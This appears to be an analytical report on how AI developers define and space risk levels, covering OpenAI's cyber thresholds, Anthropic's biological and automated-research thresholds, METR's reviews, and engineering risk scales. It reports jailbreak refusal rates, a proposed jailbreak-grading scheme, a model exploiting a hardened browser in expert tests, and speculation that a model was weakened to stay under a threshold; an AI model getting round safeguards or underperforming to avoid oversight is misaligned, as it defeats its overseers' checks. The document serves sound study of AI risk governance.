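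A developer can commit to numbers and still keep most of the benefits of judgement. Before testing, it could state the score that would clear a system, the score that would trigger safeguards, and what it will do if a score falls between them. It could let its experts overrule the scores if they publish their reasons, and require stronger reasons for removing safeguards than for adding them. Anthropic did something close to this with its virology tasks in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, scored 55% and 64%, in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic considered its other results and released it with ordinary safeguards. Because the zones were public, readers could see that the company had relied on evidence other than these two scores to clear the model.

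## How far apart to place adjacent risk levels

A developer that requires safeguards starting at a score of 50 and wants a stricter level above it has to decide how much more dangerous a system must be to reach that level. It can express the distance as added harm, as a difference in the attackers a system can help or replace, as months of progress, or as the extra safeguards required at the higher level. Levels that are close by one of these measures may be far apart by another.

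### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI defines severe harm the same way for its High and Critical levels, as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the formula for expected harm, a model at the High level mostly increases the number of attempts at existing kinds of attack. The Critical level mostly adds a better chance of success against well-defended targets and more harm per success, since OpenAI fears that a single attacker could then cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems.

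Nobody has published a dollar figure for the difference in harm between High and Critical, but figures from Anterola and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which in their view meets OpenAI's definition of High, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Almost none of this comes from attacks on critical infrastructure, because they assume only 1.2 extra attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success. Suppose a Critical model raised that chance to 60%. At $3 billion per success, infrastructure attacks would add about $2.2 billion of harm, raising the total by only 3%. If attackers also made 60 extra attempts a year instead of 1.2, infrastructure attacks would add $108 billion and the total would be 2.6 times as high. The difference in expected harm therefore depends mostly on how many people would use the new ability,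 which no test of the model can measure.

Anterola and colleagues also sort attackers into five tiers, from unskilled criminals in tier 1 to states in tier 5, with ransomware groups that attack companies in tier 3. A High system, which can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, roughly matches tier 3, and a Critical system is closer to tier 5. OpenAI reports that when its experts had Astra attack a hardened browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page.

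By this measure the levels are about two tiers apart, but the tiers are only a ranking. A developer could quantify the gap by counting capable attackers. If 2,000 criminal groups could use a Critical model to do what only 20 state teams can do now, the number of capable attackers would rise about a hundredfold. If only the 20 state teams could get access to the model, the number wouldn't rise.

The gap between adjacent levels is easiest to measure in time. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical on September 1, about seven months later. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 3.4 over seven months. Epoch AI estimates that recent progress on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been about 15 points a year, so seven months at that rate would add about 9 points.

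The dates mark decisions by the company, though. A model that OpenAI treated as High may have fallen slightly short of that level, and some version of Astra may have reached Critical before anyone tested for it. Elapsed time also depends on the pace of research. If progress had been twice as fast, the same gain in ability would have taken three and a half months.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. Astra, the first model it designated as Critical in any field, reached that level only in cybersecurity. The gap between High and Critical was therefore seven months in cybersecurity and more than 13 months in biology.

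The safeguards changed substantially despite the short interval. For a High cyber model, OpenAI's framework requires strong security, protections against misuse before release, and protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it requires the company to halt further development until adequate safeguards have been specified. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks. On September 3 it released what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model to date, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work.

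In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. These are the company's own tests and cover only one layer of the new protections, but they show that a developer can measure an improvement in safeguards as a factor.

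### From CB-1 to CB-2

Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are further apart in time. The company provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached CB-1 in May 2025, and at least 16 months later it still judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2. At 15 ECI points a year, the two thresholds are at least 20 points apart.

Anterola and colleagues match CB-1 to novices with basic scientific training, and CB-2, as worded before May 2026, to expert teams with doctorates and laboratory access. Semi-skilled people with roughly a master's degree fall between these two groups, and state weapons programmes rank above both. A developer that wanted a level between CB-1 and CB-2 could define it by the help a system gives the semi-skilled group.

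Expected harm could be far greater at CB-2 than at CB-1 because, although there are fewer attackers, their weapons are much worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a CB-1 system leads 100 novices a year to attempt an attack, 1 in 1,000 succeeds, and each success kills 1,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths a year. If a CB-2 system leads two expert teams a year to attempt an attack, 1 in 100 succeeds, and each success kills 10 million people, expected deaths are 200,000 a year, or 2,000 times as many. If each success killed 100 million, they would be 20,000 times as many. Anterola and colleagues give no values for attempts or casualties in biology because they found too little evidence.

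| Unit | High to Critical, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | CB-1 to CB-2 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1.03 to 2.6 times in the example | 2,000 to 20,000 times in the example |
| Attackers | From the work of ransomware groups to that of states | From helping novices to helping expert teams |
| Time | About 7 months | At least 16 months so far |
| Safeguards | From controls before release to a halt in development until adequate safeguards exist | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use |

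Anthropic's levels are more than twice as far apart in time as OpenAI's. They look closer together in the safeguards they require, because CB-2 extends protections that CB-1 already requires, while reaching OpenAI's Critical level can stop a project.

To measure the gap between two risk levels, a developer also has to know where each level lies. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, that it's hard to be confident whether a model passes even CB-1. In cybersecurity, they found that OpenAI's High threshold describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's threshold, but that neither of the other two companies had an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical.

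Anthropic assesses its models against a cyber Tier 2, meaning complete and autonomous operations with new attack methods and "adaptive persistence". Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below this tier, although the model scored essentially the maximum on ExploitBench. OpenAI had already designated Astra as Critical after a perfect score on the same benchmark and further tests by experts. Either the models differ in ways that ExploitBench can't measure, or the companies have set their top levels at different points.

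### Engineering scales with a stated step

Engineers use several scales on which each step stands for a known factor. Safety integrity levels, from the international standard IEC 61508, grade protective equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. A level 1 system fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times that the plant needs it, and each higher level fails a tenth as often. Engineers find the level a plant needs by dividing the accident rate without protection by the tolerable rate. If a plant would explode once in 10 years without protection and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years, the risk has to fall by a factor of 500. The plant therefore needs a level 2 system, which fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 times.

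The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale ranks accidents from 1 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Level 7 has no ceiling, so Chernobyl and Fukushima are both level 7 even though Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material. OpenAI's Critical level also has no ceiling, so a successor ten times as dangerous as Astra would still be Critical.

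Aviation regulators use wider steps. They allow a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, up to once in 100,000 flight hours. They allow a hazardous failure, which may kill a few people on board, up to once in 10 million hours, and a catastrophic one up to once in a billion. If they want each category to contribute about the same expected harm, they are treating each as about a hundred times as bad as the one before.

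| Scale | What it grades | Size of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity levels | Reliability of protective equipment | 10 times |
| Nuclear event scale | Severity of accidents | About 10 times |
| Aviation failure categories | Permitted frequency of failures | 100 times |
| Biosafety levels | Containment in laboratories | None stated |

Biosafety levels don't specify how many times more dangerous one level is than the level below it. Laboratories generally handle the bacterium that causes tuberculosis at level 3 and the Ebola virus at level 4, with no figure for the difference in danger. Biologists can manage without one because they assign organisms to levels by name, and the organisms seldom change much. An AI developer would find this harder because it has to assign a new system every few months.

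*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that US government agencies set common hazard levels for AI, and safeguards for each level, within six months. The 2026 proposal models the levels on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories. The nuclear categories depend largely on whether harm could reach only the immediate area, the whole site or the public beyond it. Measuring reach this way would be practical for AI accidents inside a company, but less so for misuse, most of which happens far from the developer.

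Tenfold steps in expected harm would be hard to use for cyberattacks if the first level were $67.9 billion a year, because the next would be $679 billion, more than the estimated $500 billion that all cybercrime costs without AI. A developer that wanted several tenfold levels would have to start much lower, perhaps with levels at $50 million, $500 million and $5 billion.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

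Many organisations grade a risk by labelling its probability and severity separately, then looking up the combination in a coloured table called a risk matrix. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this method can rank risks in the wrong order.

A risk matrix might label both probability and damage as either high or low. Probability is high if it is above 50% a year, and damage is high if it is above $500 million. The overall risk is high if both labels are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

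| Attack | Yearly probability | Damage | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $150 million | Medium | $90 million |
| B | 40% | $350 million | Low | $140 million |

A company that deals with medium risks first would start with attack A, although B is expected to do over 50% more harm. Cox showed that such errors are worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Cybercrime follows this pattern, with millions of phishing attacks and very few attacks on power grids. Cox also calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

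One reply is to build better matrices. Cox proposed design rules, including that every risk in the top class must be larger than every risk in the bottom class. E. S. Levine recommended logarithmic scales in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012). If each label covers a factor of ten, a cell for probabilities of 1% to 10% and damage of $10 million to $100 million contains expected harms from $0.1 million to $10 million. The cell for the same damage and the next higher probability contains $1 million to $100 million. Because these ranges overlap, two risks can still be ranked wrongly, but the lower-rated risk can be at most ten times as large as the higher-rated one. Risks in cells two steps apart can't be ranked in the wrong order.

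In *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), Nijs Jan Duijm accepted many of the criticisms but still found matrices useful for presenting and discussing risks. He suggested plotting risks on continuous axes instead of sorting them into cells. Defenders of matrices also point out that people often have no precise figures to multiply. That is true of AI, but Cox's example shows how much can go wrong when people combine labels as though they were figures. An AI developer should therefore estimate expected harm first, however roughly, and then assign the level.

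### How close together levels can be

Levels must be further apart than test error, or the developer can't tell which one a system belongs to. Psychologists who use Rasch models, the simplest kind of item response theory, express this through the separation index:

G = spread of true abilities / typical measurement error

Both quantities are standard deviations. In *Rating Scale Analysis* (1982), Benjamin Wright and Geofferey Masters estimated the number of levels, or strata, that a test can distinguish as

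(4G + 1) / 3

The formula takes the range from two standard deviations below the average ability to two above it, which is 4G standard errors. It adds one standard error to allow for measurement error, then divides by three because the centres of neighbouring levels must be three standard errors apart. The difference between two independent measurements has an error about 1.4 times that of each measurement, so a gap of three standard errors is just over twice the error of the difference, close to the usual 95% standard.

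Suppose a group of recent models has true ECI scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the index measures each with a standard error of 1.5. G is then 2, and the index can distinguish three levels. If the developer adds older models and the standard deviation rises to 7.5 points, G is 5 and the formula gives seven levels, but the index is no better at telling the recent models apart. The minimum distance of three standard errors, here 4.5 points, is therefore more useful for setting thresholds than the number of levels.

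Levels based on METR's time horizon need much wider spacing at the frontier. The upper limit for Mythos Preview was 3.4 times the central estimate. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, three standard errors amount to a factor of 6.6. A level at 16 hours would then need the next level at about 106 hours, which is 11 months of progress when horizons double every four months. At that precision, the measure couldn't reliably have separated two models seven months apart, which was the gap between High and Critical.

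The gap between adjacent levels must also be larger than the largest jump between successive models. Otherwise, one release could go from below High to above Critical, and the developer would need the strictest safeguards without having run the milder ones. In Epoch's data up to September 2026, the largest jump from one record score to the next was about 6 points. A developer may want a wider gap than that, since data from a longer period could well contain a larger jump and the developer's own models may improve less evenly than the industry's best.

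Lead time, the time needed to build and check the safeguards for the next level, usually requires the widest gap between levels. If lead time is nine months and the best score rises by 15 points a year, the score will rise about 11 points (15 × 9/12) before the safeguards are ready.

| Requirement | Minimum distance in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Three standard errors of 1.5 points | 4.5 |
| Largest jump between record scores | About 6 |
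| Progress during nine months of lead time | About 11 |

Levels should be at least as far apart as the largest of the three, which is 11 points. Even that assumes the first model to cross a level lands close to it. If the model overshoots by 6 points and the developer starts preparing only then, its models will advance another 11 points, to 17 above the lower level, before the new safeguards are ready.

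Faster progress also increases the minimum gap between levels. If the index rose 20 points a year instead of 15, nine months of lead time would require a gap of 15 points instead of about 11. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as reporting that a change of slope now fits its own version of the index better than the single jump it had previously described.

By these figures, the roughly 9 points between High and Critical in cybersecurity were enough to cover test error and the largest jump, but not nine months of preparation. A developer that started preparing in February would still have needed two more months in September. It could make up the difference by pausing for two months, preparing faster or starting earlier. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards early, once a system appears likely to cross a threshold. It also strengthened its cyber protections with each launch after February,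 so it didn't have to build Astra's from scratch.

### How far apart levels can be

Levels that are too far apart leave some systems with inadequate protection. Suppose a developer tolerates $50 million of harm a year, and its first set of safeguards lets through a tenth of the harm a system would otherwise cause. These safeguards are sufficient until the unprotected harm reaches $500 million a year, so the next level has to start there. If the next level started at $2 billion, a system just below it would cause almost $200 million of harm a year, about four times what the developer tolerates. If the second set of safeguards lets through only a hundredth of the harm, it is sufficient up to $5 billion.

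Danger should rise from one level to the next by no more than the factor by which the safeguards improve. If it rises by more, harm could exceed the acceptable limit near the top of the step. Safety integrity levels follow this rule, with danger and protection both rising tenfold at each level.

A developer can compare this maximum with the minimum of 11 ECI points. Mowshowitz says five points on Anthropic's version of the index roughly double the chance of success at a given task. If that holds for attacks and for Epoch's points, 11 points multiply a low starting chance by about 4.6. If nothing else changes, each new set of safeguards must then let through less than a quarter as much as the previous one. The almost fivefold improvement in Astra's refusals would be just enough. With a step of 17 points, the chance of success would rise about elevenfold, and the safeguards would have to improve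 by the same factor.

This calculation is optimistic, because a better system may also attract more attackers and increase the harm per success. Gains in refusals on a fixed set of tests may also shrink when attackers invent new jailbreaks. If a developer can't improve its safeguards as fast as the danger grows during its lead time, no spacing satisfies both limits. The developer then has to slow down or restrict who can use its systems.

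### Few levels or many

In its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI started with four levels for each kind of risk: low, medium, high and critical. It explained that monitoring gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats" and tailor its safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or below.

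OpenAI dropped the two lower levels, low and medium, from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework because, it said, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that each remaining level corresponds to specific commitments. Moving from low to medium had never required the company to do anything, which is a good reason to drop it as a trigger. But readers lost a public sign that a model was getting closer to High. OpenAI could have kept the lower levels for reporting without attaching safeguards to them.

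The revision also changed what the remaining levels allowed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. A model can therefore be High in capability and still be acceptable to release if its safeguards work.

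A developer with only two risk levels can quickly reach the top one. When OpenAI revised its framework, a critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the High cyber threshold sounded vague and the Critical one "extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical. It now has no higher cyber level to trigger stronger safeguards for Astra's successors, though it can still add safeguards case by case.

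Anterola and colleagues favour a graduated series of cyber thresholds, which they call rungs. The series runs from assisted multi-step operations, through autonomous discovery of software flaws, to autonomous break-ins against hardened targets. They put a rung at each change in the kind of attack a system makes possible, so the rungs needn't be equally far apart.

The case for separate levels is that AI systems become able to find software flaws and to break into hardened networks at different times. One set of AI agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which met the level for discovering flaws in such software. This didn't show that the agents could break into a hardened network from start to finish. A single threshold for both abilities would have counted both as reached or both as missing.

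Risk levels may not fit on a single scale. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, while its lead in finding flaws was less clear. They would therefore track the two skills separately. They would use completions of AISI's 32-step network to measure whole attacks, and a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws to measure discovery and exploitation. This gives a fuller picture of a system, but somebody still has to decide which safeguards to apply when one skill is two levels ahead of the other.

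More levels also mean more borderline decisions. If two levels are 11 points apart and a model's score has a 95% interval of 3 points either side, the interval will include one of the levels for scores in about 6 of those 11 points. If the developer adds a level halfway between them, nearly every score in the range becomes borderline. The extra level is still worthwhile if its safeguards are cheap, because a wrong decision then has little consequence.

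Finer grading works better for jailbreaks, where a company can match the speed and effort of its response to the severity of each one. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that companies would score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four properties, including the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. They would then combine the scores into a rating from low to critical.

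Cox's objection applies to any such total that is a plain sum. A jailbreak that unlocks no dangerous capability but scores 3 on the other three properties would get 9 points. One that scores 2 on all four would get only 8, even though it gives attackers dangerous help. Multiplying the scores would put them in the right order, with 0 for the harmless jailbreak and 16 for the other. A company can also correct a jailbreak's inflated rating within days, but it can't easily undo a decision to publish a model's weights.

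### Defining the next level before reaching it

A developer can't prepare for the next level until it knows what that level requires, however far apart the levels are. Anthropic addressed this in its 2023 policy by defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promising to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, "and so on". The promise covered both the capabilities that would require ASL-4 and the tests that would give warning of them.

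Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without publicly defining ASL-4, which it had promised to do. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision, which had changed what the ASL numbers meant. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that these were only high-level descriptions, without the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised.

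Anthropic therefore kept part of the original promise. It could say roughly what ASL-4 was for, and it concluded that Opus 4 didn't need it, but outsiders had no published test they could use to check that conclusion. A careful reader could find the change to the promise in a marked-up copy of the policy, but it wasn't in the company's main list of changes.

The original promise was also weaker than the spacing rules require. A developer that defines the next level on the day it reaches the current one has only the time between the two levels to build safeguards. If the levels are seven months apart and the safeguards need nine months of lead time, it would have to define the next level two months before reaching the current one. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to describe at least one tier their models haven't reached, but doesn't specify how far in advance they must describe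 it.

OpenAI had defined the Critical level well in advance, but not the safeguards it would require. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework again before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra as Critical under the 2025 version, two weeks after announcing a rewrite of the framework. Along with the designation, it set out what the safeguards for a Critical model had to achieve and judged that Astra's were good enough for release.

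## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of AI progress

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the pace of its AI progress had crossed a threshold of twice an earlier baseline, when most estimates put it slightly lower. Unlike a hacking system, which can harm people directly, AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous because it brings every other dangerous ability closer. Developers then have fewer months to build the safeguards for each risk level.

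### Two ways to cross the threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can cross the automated-research threshold in its policy. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace.

For the threshold to apply, the pace of progress must double, and it must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would speed up progress even further. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. The company need only "observe or expect" the doubling,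 so a forecast can trigger the threshold as well as a measurement.

The policy distinguishes a doubled pace from doubled productivity. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks of human work and ten weeks of waiting for computer experiments to run. If AI makes the people twice as productive, the project takes 15 weeks instead of 20, which is only 1.3 times as fast. If it makes them 12 times as productive, the project takes just under 11 weeks, or 1.85 times as fast. The project can't reach twice its old speed unless the experiments also get faster, however productive the people become.

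Anthropic's employees did report a factor of 12. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was the average answer among those using the company's most capable internal model, and double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't equal an acceleration of the whole company. Even if the answers were accurate, the example shows that the pace of progress could still be less than doubled.

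The test of replacing all research staff is much harder to meet, because a company can double its pace with all its researchers still in their jobs. Anthropic didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2 was close to meeting it. METR noted, however, that the model solved most tasks on an internal benchmark of research problems, which represent about a month of unpublished academic work. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them, not by making its own contributions.

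### Estimates just under 2

Anthropic gave little attention to acceleration in its first risk report, in February 2026. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

In its second report, published on August 14, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because models were getting nearly everything right on its most concrete tests, so further gains no longer showed.

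METR's staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and the unredacted August report. They published two documents on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

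The second document covered the situation in October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 and included three unreleased models. The newest of these, Model 4, had finished training in September or October.

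On November 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a variant of the slightly older Model 3. It wrote in the system card that it didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus for its stock market listing, in which it and its existing shareholders hoped to sell up to $64.4 billion of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the amended version, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold had been met. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

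| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Times baseline | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | None reported |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | None reported |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

### What the index can resolve

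Most of these figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers plot each model's score against its date, fit one straight line to the models before October 2025 and another to the later ones, and divide the second slope by the first. Anthropic now prefers a change of slope to a single jump. The distinction matters because a single exceptional model followed by progress at the old pace would make the second line higher but no steeper.

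This method can't distinguish 1.97 times the baseline pace from 2 times. If the baseline is 15 points a year, Epoch's estimate of recent progress across the industry, a company at 1.97 times baseline gains 14.8 points in six months and a company at 2 times gains 15.0, a difference of about 0.2 points. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the two companies' scores would take more than three years to move one standard error apart.

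Uncertainty in the slope is a bigger problem than uncertainty in any single score. Suppose a company measures five models at equal intervals over a year, again with a standard error of 1.5 points each, and finds a slope of 28.5 points a year. The 95% interval for the slope extends about 3.7 points either side of that estimate. Even if the company knows that the baseline is exactly 15 points a year, the interval for the pace runs from 1.65 to 2.15 times baseline.

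The baseline is uncertain too. A rate of 28.5 points a year would be 2.2 times a baseline of 13 and 1.7 times a baseline of 17. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's second comparison, with its fastest extended period of progress without AI, guards against this if the company has a faster period on record.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

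Calculating a pace also requires an interval scale, and an index of this kind is one only by convention. On the exponential version of Epoch's index, which fits the results just as well, a steady 15 points a year becomes yearly gains that are each about 4.5 times the last, so progress would always be speeding up. Defining the threshold in years of progress doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide how far the old trend would have reached by now. The figure of 1.9 assumes that the trend would have continued as a straight line on this particular index.

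### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic had reached a similar view in August. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

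AI's share of the speedup matters because of how Anthropic defines its baseline. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI then makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be now. The speedup is therefore close to 2 when measured against Anthropic's earlier pace, but well below 2 when measured against its present pace without AI.

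Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other companies a roadmap for going faster.

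### A model below the threshold and a company above it

Anthropic's statements of November 9 and 10 can both be true. In the system card, the company asked whether using Mythos 5.2 internally had doubled its overall rate of progress. In the prospectus, it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". If Anthropic's pace is now 1.88 times baseline and it expects the next model to raise that to 2.1, the company has met the threshold even though Mythos 5.2 hasn't.

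In his post on Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz argues that the model itself should have counted as meeting the threshold. Anthropic had refitted its trend 100 times to see how much the result varied, and 32 of the refits gave a speedup factor of 2 or more. He concludes that the company couldn't rule out a doubling. If 32% is a fair estimate of the probability, the rule that weighs misses against false alarms would favour safeguards whenever a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

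Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 supports his argument. Doubt about a biological threshold was enough for the company to apply stronger protections to that model. In the Mythos 5.2 card, however, it treated a similar degree of doubt as a reason to say that the model hadn't met the threshold for AI progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also thought that the acceleration threshold "has already been crossed", judging from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

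Mowshowitz goes further and finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay under 2, since METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. He gives no direct evidence, and weakening the model would have gained Anthropic little, because the company declared the threshold met a day later and could still use the stronger version for its own research.

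Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his post on the August report, that if a model crossed a threshold only technically and this seemed harmless, the laboratory would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. In November, Anthropic instead declared a threshold met while its published estimates for current models were still below it.

### What followed the determination

The measures triggered by the threshold don't require Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company also plans to search for jailbreaks more effectively than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

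On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, with exemptions for safety, security and alignment work. At 30 index points a year, a company gains about 3.5 points in six weeks and 1.2 points in 14 days. The 14-day gain is smaller than the example's standard error of 1.5, so no one could tell from the index whether the 14-day rule had slowed progress.

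Anthropic told investors on October 26 that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can verify the delay.

McCandlish had promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy, but it seems not to have come out by the end of November. METR published further tests of public models on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

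### Other rules based on the pace of progress

OpenAI set a much higher factor in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent. The High level is closer to a measure of productivity, since it requires the model to help each researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would.

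In 2024, Anthropic expressed its own doubling in terms of effective compute. Effective compute was growing about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year meant growth by a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000. A company could double its pace in effective compute without doubling its pace in benchmark scores, or the reverse.

A regulator could also base a trigger on how far a model is ahead of the trend, such as the seven months that Anterola and colleagues cite for Claude Mythos Preview in writing exploits. Falling just short of a doubled pace would then matter less. A company that doubles its pace gets seven months ahead of its old trend after seven months, and a company at 1.97 times its old pace gets there about a week later. Under Anthropic's rule, the second company would never reach the threshold if it stayed at that pace.

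The drawback of a rule based on leads is that one exceptional model can trigger it even if progress then returns to its old pace. Such a model may need stronger safeguards at once, but it doesn't show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Whether danger changes at a factor of 2

The danger does not change suddenly when the pace doubles, or at any other threshold on a continuous curve. Suppose two risk levels are 11 index points apart, which gives a developer almost nine months to prepare at 15 points a year. At 1.97 times that pace it has about four and a half months, and at 2.00 times it has two days less. Either way, it has only about half the time it needs, and would have to place the levels about 22 points apart to get the nine months back.

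The feedback from AI to AI research could have a critical point, but not at any particular pace. Suppose better models increase the pace of research by an amount g, the models that result increase it by a further rg, the next by r<sup>2</sup>g, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total increase approaches

g + rg + r<sup>2</sup>g + … = g / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total increase in pace is eventually twice the first increase, and if r is 0.9, it is ten times the first increase. If r is 1 or more, the increases add up without limit until something else stops them. A company at 2.5 times baseline with r at 0.5 may be near its ceiling, while one at 1.5 times baseline with r at 1.1 is at the start of runaway growth.

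Anthropic requires that further acceleration seem likely in an attempt to capture r, which is harder to measure than the pace itself. After ten rounds, the total increase is 9.6g if r is 0.99 and 10.5g if r is 1.01, so the two cases look almost the same for a long time. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

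The choice of 2 is therefore a convention, and it made this decision harder. Anthropic's interval of 1.62 to 2.28 leaves little doubt that progress on the index has sped up, but it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. If the threshold had been 1.5, the whole interval would have been above it, and the dispute would have been about the baseline and the role of AI.

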